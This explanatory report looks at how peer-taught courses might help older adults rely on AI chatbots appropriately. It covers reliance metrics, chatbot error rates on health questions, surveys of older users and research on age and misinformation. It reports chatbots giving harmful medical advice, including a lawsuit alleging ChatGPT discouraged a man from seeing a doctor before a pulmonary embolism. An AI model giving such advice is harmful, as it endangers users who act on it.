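# Peer education and older adults' reliance on AI chatbots

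## What calibrated reliance on a chatbot means and how it is measured

Calibrated reliance on a chatbot means accepting its answers when they are right and rejecting or checking them when they are wrong. A chatbot is an AI assistant that answers questions in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Older people increasingly ask chatbots about health, money and public services, and some follow wrong answers while others turn down good ones. One proposed remedy is peer education. In a peer-taught course, a trained older adult who is not a professional teacher instructs other older adults. A full test of such a course would need older learners, a peer teacher, and a count of the right and the wrong chatbot answers that learners act on before and after it, and no known trial has all of these. ("Older" has no fixed meaning in this research: studies draw the line at 50, 55, 60 or 65.)

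People over-rely on a chatbot when they accept a wrong answer and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Suppose a 72-year-old woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it. If the chatbot says the combination is fine and she takes ibuprofen for a month as a result, she has over-relied. If it correctly tells her to speak to a pharmacist first, but she ignores the advice because she has heard that chatbots make things up and takes the ibuprofen anyway, she has under-relied. Because she takes the same drug in both cases, nobody could tell the two mistakes apart without knowing what the chatbot answered and whether it was correct.

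Over-reliance makes the news more easily than under-reliance. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, until he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism in July 2025. Under-reliance also does harm, though it seldom leads to a court case. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes the physician Robert Wachter, who encourages patients to use these tools because doctors are hard to reach and to afford, and because the advice is better than "what you would get from your second cousin".

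### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The woman relied on the chatbot too much in the first story and too little in the second, but her reliance may not have matched her trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it switched off because engaging it takes too long. People may also rely on someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone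 who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still their best option.

Lee and See had industrial machinery in mind. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" for the first kind of failure and "disuse" for the second, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

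If people's trust in a system can differ from how they use it, a questionnaire about trust is a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The ratings themselves were also a problem in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), in which Ventura, Katzke and colleagues had 418 UK adults (aged 18 and over) each view 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Participants found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or from their estimate of its accuracy, and their ratings did not get closer to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases.

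Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, yet researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users agree with an AI system and follow it. A paper can therefore report a finding about trust when it has recorded only behaviour. This matters less for judging a course, since the aim is to change behaviour, but it is a reason to read the word "trust" in a study's title with some care.

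Their second, more serious objection is that calibration presupposes that somebody knows the correct answer. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who follows a correct recommendation for the shortest path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and is hurt. It is unclear whether the hiker's reliance was appropriate. The same difficulty arises with pensions. A tester can look up the answer to "At what age can I claim?", but the answer to "Should I put off claiming?" depends on how long a person will live and what they want the money for. The measures below work only for questions of the first sort.

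### Counting acceptances of right and wrong answers

The simplest way to measure calibrated reliance is to record the percentage of the chatbot's right answers that a person accepts and the percentage of its wrong answers that they accept. The percentage of wrong answers accepted is the rate of over-reliance, and the percentage of right answers not accepted is the rate of under-reliance.

Measuring calibrated reliance requires counting both over-reliance and under-reliance, but researchers often report only one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. If an experiment counts only over-reliance, a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI,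 warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and marking people down for changing them.

Combining the two percentages into one score also hides which of them changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from participants following right advice more often. When the advice was wrong, they correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

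Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns the two percentages into two quantities that are easier to interpret. The first is discrimination, how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

The second is response bias, the person's general readiness to accept, whatever the truth of the answer:

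c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. The value of c is negative for someone who leans towards accepting answers and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to AI advice with these same signs. Other authors count a caught error as the "hit", which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so c values from two papers are directly comparable only if both define a hit the same way.

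If a learner accepts all ten of the chatbot's right answers in a short quiz, the score is 100%, and the z of 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. With so few items, a single answer can still change d′ considerably, so a ten-question quiz at the end of a course provides little information about any one learner.

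Counting correct decisions would miss a difference that d′ and c together can show. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that people using two different systems can perform equally well but need different amounts of evidence before they act, so they make different kinds of mistake. A course may change either measure. For example, telling learners to be careful can shift c without changing d′.

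### What the person thought beforehand

Acceptance rates have a blind spot. If the woman with the sore knee already knew that ibuprofen was a bad idea and the chatbot confirmed it, her "acceptance" reveals nothing about how she handles advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show the AI's answer, then ask again. They drop every case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. What remains gives two ratios:

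Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person stood firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly calibrated person would score 1 on each. In the experiment that introduced them, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw plain AI advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. They mostly kept their own view, so they avoided most of the bad advice but also missed most of the good advice. Adding explanations raised relative AI reliance to 38.87%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and barely changed relative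 self-reliance. The participants' average age was 27.5, so these percentages are no guide to what people of 70 would do.

Berger and colleagues found the same stubbornness on a larger scale, in ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When people disagreed with an AI system, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The formulas above give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, and the positive c means these people leaned towards rejecting the AI's answers. They would have looked far more accepting if the count had included cases in which they agreed with the AI from the start, so two studies can disagree about whether users are gullible or stubborn simply because they counted different cases.

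The two-step procedure fits older people's everyday questions poorly, since many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. Requiring an initial answer also changes the behaviour under study. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people over-rely less when they must commit to a judgement before they see the advice. A trial that measured a course this way would therefore give both groups a little extra training.

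### Two imaginary courses

Suppose a chatbot gives a learner 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The learner makes a good decision by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Before any training, the learner accepts 95% of the right answers (85.5) and rejects 20% of the wrong ones (2), making 87.5 good decisions. Course A gives learners a general warning that chatbots make mistakes, while Course B teaches them a way to check answers.

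| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 87.5 |
| After Course A | 75% | 60% | 0.42 | −0.46 | 71.5 |
| After Course B | 93% | 40% | 1.73 | −0.61 | 89.7 |

Course A cuts over-reliance by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, but the learner now makes 16 fewer good decisions per hundred, because the course saved them from accepting two wrong answers and led them to reject 18 more right ones. The d′ column shows that the learner has also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An evaluation that tested learners only on wrong answers would still count the course as a success. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often make this mistake, conflating how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. Course B halves over-reliance while leading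 the learner to reject fewer than two more right answers per hundred.

In this example, however, a learner who uncritically accepted all 100 answers would make 90 good decisions, slightly more than the graduate of Course B. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when person and machine together do better than either would alone, so Course B narrowly fails their standard.

Course B still has two points in its favor. First, some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong answer does even 6% more harm than rejecting a right one, Course B does better than accepting everything, and with medicines the gap in harm can be far larger. (Course A needs a ratio of nine to one just to match the untrained learner, and Course B does better than Course A at any ratio.) Second, the learner has not yet made full use of the new skill. Someone with Course B's d′ of 1.73 who was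 more inclined to accept answers, taking about 98% of right ones and 66% of wrong ones, would reach 92 good decisions. A learner who can spot errors should therefore still accept most answers and reject only those that look clearly bad.

### Why the share of wrong answers decides how much doubt is useful

The best amount of doubt follows from a formula. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states it for people who hunt for errors. Turned round to fit people who accept answers, it reads:

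threshold = (share of answers that are wrong ÷ share that are right) × (what is at stake in a wrong answer ÷ what is at stake in a right one)

The stake in a wrong answer is the benefit of rejecting it plus the harm of accepting it, and the stake in a right answer is the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it. The threshold is how strongly the signs must favour "right" before accepting an answer makes sense. If 10% of answers are wrong and the stakes are equal, the threshold is one ninth, so a person should accept an answer unless the signs favour "wrong" more than nine times as strongly as "right". If half the answers are wrong and the stakes are equal, the threshold is one, so a person should accept an answer only when the signs favour "right". Multiplying the stake in a wrong answer by nine in the first case would also raise the threshold to one.

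The two courses show how much the share of wrong answers matters. The next table keeps each learner's acceptance rates fixed and changes only that share.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Accepting everything | Before training | After Course A | After Course B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 74.0 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 89.7 |
| 24 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 76.5 |

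Course A does no good until half of all answers are wrong. Course B improves on no training once errors pass about 5%, and on blind acceptance once they pass about 10%. Laboratory studies tend to have error rates like those at the bottom of the table. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was right about 86% of the time overall, but they chose the 16 reviews so that half the advice was wrong. This is sensible for measuring reactions to errors but gives a misleading picture of daily life, where suspicion that helps in the experiment may do considerable harm.

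### How often chatbots are wrong now

So what is the error rate? The figures reported in 2026 are mostly about health, and they differ widely because the tests do.

ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026) reports a Pennsylvania State University study in which about 76% of answers to health questions were accurate, which is the source of the 24% row in the table. *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study and lists the models as ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-8b, all from 2024 or earlier. The NOHARM benchmark tests more recent models on 100 clinical cases, with an answer key from 29 physicians. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for the best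 model, GPT-5.5, to 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. These figures count dangerous advice rather than all wrong answers. The difference between models matters as much as the level of harm, because it means no single level of trust in chatbots would be right for every user.

Chatbots do much worse on tests designed to be difficult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study in which chatbots worked through 29 textbook cases as a medical student might, jumped to conclusions, and were wrong 80% of the time. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers an audit whose questions were written to steer the models towards misinformation. Houston's (2026) *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, apparently about the same audit, reports that a fifth of answers were "highly problematic". A retired person asking an ordinary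 question should not expect either rate.

An answer can also be wrong because it leaves something out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against lists of points that physicians thought an answer should contain. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. On 413 questions that called for emergency care, they directed the reader to it with suitable urgency 94.9% of the time. An older reader who checks every sentence of such a summary may find each one true and still lack a warning they needed. Measures based on whether people accept or reject an answer handle this badly, because the right response is to accept what the summary says and look for what it omits.

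A chatbot's accuracy also depends on the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK one of ten medical scenarios and had them consult either a chatbot or any source they liked. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots given the full scenario directly identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. When members of the public asked the questions, those figures fell to under 35% and about 44%. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* adds that about half the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out symptoms or giving too little detail. Two participants described the same headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light slightly differently, and one was advised to rest in a dark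 room while the other was told to go to hospital at once. A course could therefore reduce the errors its learners face by teaching them what to include in a question, even before teaching them to doubt the answers.

These rates do not apply to questions about news, pension rules or bus timetables, where errors have different causes and wrong answers do different amounts of harm. A learner needs a rough sense of the rate for each kind of question.

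Chatbots' error rates also change. The Star reports that OpenAI said in response to the trial by Bean and colleagues that it had already retired the model they tested, and that its current models were much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but any course that outlasts a model will face changing error rates. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which nobody can spot. A rule such as "be suspicious when the answer looks like this" works only on systematic errors, and only while chatbots keep making them. Once a new model stops making them, the rule catches nothing but still leads people to reject right answers that look the same. Even a skill that still works on the new model can do slight harm if errors become rare enough.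 If errors fell from 24 per hundred to three and the learner's habits stayed the same, Course B would go from adding eight good decisions per hundred to losing nearly one.

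## Surveys and interviews: how older people use and trust chatbots

Whether a learner should doubt chatbots more or less depends on how much they already doubt them. Pollsters in the United States have asked people over 50 about AI several times since 2024. Many older people say they do not trust what AI produces, yet more of them use it every year.

### How many use chatbots, and for what

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown by age. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults for it in February 2026.

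| % of US adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66 | 42 | 23 |
| Use one daily | 31 | 19 | 7 |
| Use one to search for information | 54 | 37 | 20 |
| Use one to get medical advice | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Extremely or very confident in using one | 31 | 12 | 6 |
| Read AI summaries above search results | 72 | 59 | 38 |

Pew's 2024 figures for ever using a chatbot were 25% at ages 50 to 64 and 12% at 65 and over. They are only roughly comparable with the later figures, because Pew worded the 2024 question differently and asked it only of people who had heard of chatbots.

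Most of the age gap in asking chatbots medical questions disappears among people who use them. About 48% of users aged 65 and over get medical advice from a chatbot (11 ÷ 23), against 41% of users under 30, a difference that could be due to chance. But only about a quarter of users aged 65 and over call themselves extremely or very confident, compared with nearly half of users under 30.

People can also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Among people aged 65 and over, 38% read the AI summaries above search results, and another 14% are not sure whether they do. A course that recruited only chatbot users would miss many of these people.

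Small changes to a survey question can greatly affect these figures. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026 that listed eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot. The survey counted 32% of people aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those aged 65 and over as health users, well above February's figures for "medical advice". Some of the increase may be real growth over four months, but the list also includes people who would not describe looking up a lab result as getting advice.

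The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) reports that AARP, the US membership organisation for people over 50, found use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) rising from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025 among people aged 50 and over. Slides from OATS, AARP's technology-training service, put the 2024 figure at 18%. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), about eight in ten people of the same age said they had used some form of AI, but this question was much broader. One woman, for example, mentioned her Netflix recommendations.

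OpenAI can count messages instead of relying on people's memories. OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life*, published in September 2026, reports that people aged 55 and over once sent 6% of US ChatGPT messages and that their share has since grown. That could mean there are more older users or that the same ones are writing more often. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* uses self-reported ages, and its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) leaves out business and education accounts. Message counts are good evidence that use is growing, but they don't show what people do with the answers.

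### Why use grows while trust stays low

In early 2024 the University of Michigan polled 3,379 people aged 50 and over. MLO's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information* reports that 74% would have very little or no trust in AI-generated health information. The question was hypothetical for most of them, since only 18% of older adults used generative AI that year, according to OATS.

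In February 2025, the university's National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97, and 46% had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. That is 28 percentage points lower than a year earlier, but the two results can't be compared directly because the earlier question was about health information and the later one was about information in general, where a mistake may matter less.

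Part of the contradiction comes from averaging two different groups. In the 2025 poll, 70% of people who had used AI had some or a lot of trust in what it generates, against 34% of those who had not. ("AI" here included voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and 55% had used it.) Combining these percentages gives four groups of roughly the following sizes:

| % of people aged 50–97 | Some or a lot of trust | Little or no trust |
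|---|---|---|
| Have used AI | 39 | 16 |
| Have not used AI | 15 | 30 |

Trusting users and distrustful non-users make up about 70% of the total, and together they could explain reports of both rising use and widespread distrust. The remaining 31% are harder to explain because they use AI without trusting it or trust it without using it. Their stated trust is a poor guide to whether they use AI, and a worse one to whether they follow its answers.

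Some non-users may simply have no use for a chatbot. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), a news report on a survey of adults of all ages, notes that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using one. It is unclear whether these people would reject a correct answer from a chatbot.

A second explanation is that "trust" covers several different worries. In February 2026, AARP surveyed 1,031 people aged 50 and over. Of those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question and 62% expected to do so in the next year. Yet 69% of all respondents, including those who didn't use AI, were not comfortable sharing personal health information with an AI health tool. Their most common reason was that they would rather have a doctor explain their health (63%), followed by fear that companies would share or sell the information without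 consent (61%). Fewer (57%) cited concern about who would be accountable for wrong or harmful guidance.

Concern about privacy could explain what AARP describes as a gap between use and trust. A woman who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen but keeps her test results to herself may fully believe the answer and object only to who else might read the question. Her caution could even make the answer worse, since missing details seemed to cause many of the mistakes in the trial by Bean and colleagues. AARP did not test whether privacy concerns lead to worse answers.

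People may also judge AI in general more harshly than a particular answer they receive. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that nearly all users of health chatbots, across all ages, considered the information helpful. But these people had chosen to use a chatbot, so their satisfaction cannot be compared directly with distrust among the whole population over 50. A fair test would be to ask the same people about AI in general and then about an answer they had just read.

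The third explanation, that people come to trust AI by using it, also fits the gap between 70% and 34%, but so does the reverse, that people who already trust AI try it first. If experience builds trust, overall trust should rise as use spreads. If trusting people simply try AI first, overall trust should stay the same, while trust among users should fall because newcomers are more sceptical. Michigan's two polls asked different questions, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

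*Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in AI before and after a small workshop at a retirement community in the Pacific Northwest. Residents were taught about AI for half an hour, watched a 15-minute demonstration of a voice-enabled chatbot and then tried it for 45 minutes. Of the 35 who attended, 25 completed the surveys, more than half of them aged 80 or over. Their confidence in using AI rose by 0.63 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.66, where d is the change divided by the standard deviation). Their understanding of why the chatbot gave certain answers rose by 0.93 points (d = 0.93). Trust in AI rose less, and the change could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). With 25 people and no comparison group, the workshop is weak evidence either way, but it gives no strong reason to think that a first session makes older people too trusting.

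### What older people want to know about an answer

The residents' comments, such as "Show me the sources" and "Not for medical or financial use," were more pointed than their ratings. Chen and colleagues borrow the phrase "digitally discerning" from earlier work to describe older adults who apply a lifelong habit of checking things to new technology.

The description may well fit these residents, 18 of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. But they had also just listened to a talk on the limits of chatbots and used a chatbot instructed not to give medical advice, so some of their discernment may have come from the lesson. The Pew figures show that many other older people do ask medical questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the workshop moved residents from "blind trust to informed reliance", but they measured attitudes and did not test whether residents would accept or reject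 a wrong answer.

Other older people have also asked for explanations. Georgia Tech's *New Study Shows Explainability is a Must for Older Adults* describes interviews that Niharika Mathur, a doctoral candidate, conducted with 23 older adults who live alone and use voice assistants such as Alexa or Google Home. The university gives no age range. Mathur found that they are unlikely to trust an assistant unless it explains its suggestions clearly, and many felt that its designers had left people like them out. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gleaton in which older adults frequently questioned AI systems and expected usable explanations if they were to keep using the systems.

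Explanations may not improve their decisions, since those in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people override wrong advice. An older person who gets the explanation she wants may therefore trust the assistant more without getting better at catching its mistakes. The sources that the retirement-community residents wanted are more promising, because a reader can check the answer against them. But this only helps if she opens them, which is harder when a voice assistant reads the answer aloud.

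### Who might come to a course

Demand for lessons looks strong. In Michigan's 2025 poll, 81% of people aged 50 and over wanted to learn more about the risks of AI and 58% about its benefits. Half felt confident that they could tell when AI-generated information was wrong, though only 6% were very confident. At least 31% of the sample, or more than six in ten of the confident half, must have felt confident and still wanted to learn about the risks. A course on AI errors could therefore appeal to confident people as well as anxious ones.

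In *AI Literacy Education for Older Adults*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people in Singapore a similar question and let them answer in their own words. Their online survey reached 103 people aged 50 and over (average age 64) through one social service organisation. About half wanted to learn about AI for its benefits, 41% to cope in the future, and 28% to avoid its dangers. It seems that far more people will agree that they want to learn about risks than will raise the subject themselves. The countries and samples differ, but an organiser might still attract more people by promising something useful than by promising warnings.

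When Tang and colleagues asked what made learning about AI difficult, 21% mentioned trouble understanding the material, often adding that they needed someone to guide them, and 12% did not know where to start. Offered four kinds of class, 59% chose the one built on hands-on activities. About a fifth said they would enjoy learning more with patient, friendly teachers or with fellow learners, and one respondent suggested groups of five to ten. These answers are encouraging for peer education, though people who want a patient teacher may not want one their own age. Tang and colleagues recommend exploring peer learning, but with a chatbot that plays the part of an older learner. The survey did not measure whether people learn more from the classes they prefer, and because the invitations went out by email, it missed people who do not use email.

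An organiser can use surveys like these to learn who might sign up and what worries they would bring, but not to identify who accepts wrong answers. In the Michigan poll, 57% of people who had used AI were confident they could spot its errors, against 41% of those who had not. The poll did not test whether respondents could spot errors, so practice may have made users better at it or only more confident.

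One class can include people who trust chatbots too much and people who trust them too little. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* quotes one man over 50 who uses AI to help him choose food, medicine and medical procedures, and another who will never touch it because "I think it's a scam". A class of 20 that matched the Michigan poll would include about eight people who had used AI and trusted it at least somewhat, three who had used it but had little or no trust in it, three who trusted it but had not used it, and six who had done neither. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might protect some of the eight who had used AI and trusted it. The nine with little or no trust have probably heard the warning already, and hearing it again could lead them to reject more correct answers, as the learners in the imaginary Course A did.

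The teacher also could not tell from a show of hands who relies on the chatbot. One of the eight users who trust it may check everything she reads, and one of the three who distrust it may follow it anyway because he cannot get a doctor's appointment. To find out, the teacher would have to show the class some answers, including a few wrong ones, and see which ones each person accepts.

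## Web records and judgement tests: age and misinformation

Researchers have studied older people's responses to false news for much longer than their responses to chatbot answers, and the findings seem to conflict. Older Americans visit and share more false or low-quality news than younger ones do, but when asked which headlines are true, older people do about as well as younger people, or better. The reason matters for anyone planning a course on chatbots. If older people share false stories because they cannot recognise them, they may also miss a chatbot's errors. But if political loyalty explains the sharing, it is a poor guide to what they would do with an answer about ibuprofen.

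### What older people share and visit

For *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) examined the Facebook profiles of 1,191 US survey respondents who had given permission, and counted links to websites that journalists and academics had listed as publishers of fake news. Only 8.5% of respondents shared an article from these sites during the 2016 election campaign. People over 65 shared 0.75 such articles on average, against 0.26 in the next-oldest group. After allowing for ideology, education and the number of links people posted, the over-65s shared nearly seven times as many as the youngest adults.

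Later accounts often repeat the sevenfold figure, but it is very imprecise. Only 101 people in the sample shared any fake news, and the standard error allows for anything from about one and a half times to nearly 30 times. With a different list of websites, the gap was between three and four times, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Age did not predict how much hard news people shared, so the older users were not just posting more of everything.

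A small number of people share most of the fake news on Twitter. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 accounts to voter records and found that 0.1% of them, or about 16 accounts, posted 80% of the links to fake news sources. They suspected that many of these accounts were partly automated. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, found little sign of automation in a much larger panel from the 2020 election. Of 664,391 voters, 2,107 posted 80% of the fake news, apparently by manually retweeting other people's posts. Their average age was 58, 17 years above the panel average. A few such people can greatly raise the average for their age group even when most people their age share nothing false.

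Evidence on health is more recent and closer to what people ask chatbots. The University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* describes a study by the communication scholar Ben Lyons and others, published in *Nature Aging* in February 2026. They tracked the browsing of 1,059 US adults (exact number from HealthDay, 2026) for four weeks. Only 13% visited any low-credibility health sites, and these visits made up 3% of all health browsing. Older people look up health information more often, but that does not fully explain their greater exposure, because low-credibility sites also made up a larger share of their health visits.

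The university also reports that a tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of the visits to these sites. This is less striking given that only 13% of participants visited the sites at all. If they had all visited equally often, a tenth of the participants would still have made 77% of the visits.

Henry reports in *Older people are more likely to be exposed to online health misinformation* that exposure was concentrated among people over 60. Older participants watched less YouTube than younger ones, but a larger share of what they watched came from low-credibility sources.

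### How well older people judge headlines

The conflict between web records and headline tests could arise because researchers recruited different people for each. *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) avoided this problem by using both with the same people. It drew on three surveys from 2018 with 9,944 US adults, about 4,400 of whom also let the researchers record their web visits. Respondents aged 60 and over were five percentage points more likely than those under 30 to visit a dubious news site, and they made about 14 more visits to mainstream news sites.

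Respondents rated headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Those aged 60 and over rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than the under-30s, but they also rated mainstream headlines 0.16 points lower. The gap between their ratings of mainstream and false news, which Lyons and colleagues call discernment, was therefore almost the same as the youngest group's. Age seems to have shifted response bias (c) while leaving discrimination (d′) almost unchanged.

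This comparison holds political knowledge and interest constant. Both rise with age, so older people might do better in practice than the adjusted figures suggest. A programming error caused everyone in the first two surveys to see tips for spotting false news, so Lyons and colleagues checked their conclusions against people in the third survey who had not seen the tips.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about older people in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*. They pooled 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people aged 18 to 88 made 256,337 judgements about headlines. Discrimination rose with age (β = 0.38; the average participant's discrimination was 1.19), and so did the tendency to call headlines false (β = −0.19). Their sign convention is the reverse of the one used here for c, so a negative value means a tendency to answer "false".

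How researchers recruited participants made a bigger difference than age. People recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, were better at telling true news from false than those from another panel, Lucid (β = 0.60). Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who join online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. This evidence therefore leaves out older people who don't join such studies, and they may be the ones who most need a course.

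Judgement may also weaken at very advanced ages. *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic* (Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared adults aged 18 to 35 with those aged 61 to 87. Participants read 12 full-length news articles, some real and some fake, between May and October 2020 (UPI, 2022). The two groups did about equally well overall, but the "oldest old" were more susceptible to fake news (University of Florida, 2022). A survey that puts everyone over 60 into one group could miss this difference.

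*The age of misinformation* (Ramos and Van Boven, 2026) applied signal detection theory to the responses of 697 Brazilians and 1,716 Americans around their countries' 2022 elections. Participants aged 18 to 80 saw political headlines, such as a false report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Age did not reliably predict how well people told true headlines from false ones, either when they judged accuracy or when they said what they would share. It did predict partisan bias in both tasks, even after allowing for income and education. In CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why*, Van Boven explains that older participants "had different standards of evaluating evidence" depending on which side a headline favoured.

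One of these projects found that the ability to tell true headlines from false ones improves with age, and the others found little or no overall difference. None found that people over 60 in general are worse at it.

### Why good judges might still share false stories

Partisanship is the explanation with the most direct support. Lyons and colleagues measured how much higher people rated a headline when it favoured their own party, using mainstream headlines, false ones and "hyperpartisan" ones, which are heavily slanted but that no fact-checker has rated false.

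| Rise in rated accuracy when a headline favours the reader's party (points on a four-point scale) | Ages 18–29 | Ages 60+ |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream headlines | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| False headlines | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 0.48 | 0.86 |

The hyperpartisan row helps to explain the puzzle, because people aged 60 and over were as good as the young at telling mainstream headlines from false ones but worse at telling mainstream headlines from hyperpartisan ones. Most headline tests leave out hyperpartisan headlines, but researchers who study web records usually count every visit to a listed site, and many of those sites publish slanted stories as well as invented ones. Some of the "fake news" in the web records may therefore be slanted news that older readers find convincing.

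The tests also use equal numbers of false stories favouring each party, while most dubious content online in the United States leans right. *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which Lyons argued that this mismatch can make partisans look like good judges. An older Republican might, for example, reject 95% of the false stories that favour Democrats but only 60% of those that favour Republicans, while a younger reader rejects 75% of both kinds. In a balanced test, the older reader rejects 77.5% of the false stories, more than the younger reader. But if 90% of the false stories they see online favour Republicans, the older reader rejects only 63.5%, while the younger reader still rejects 75%.

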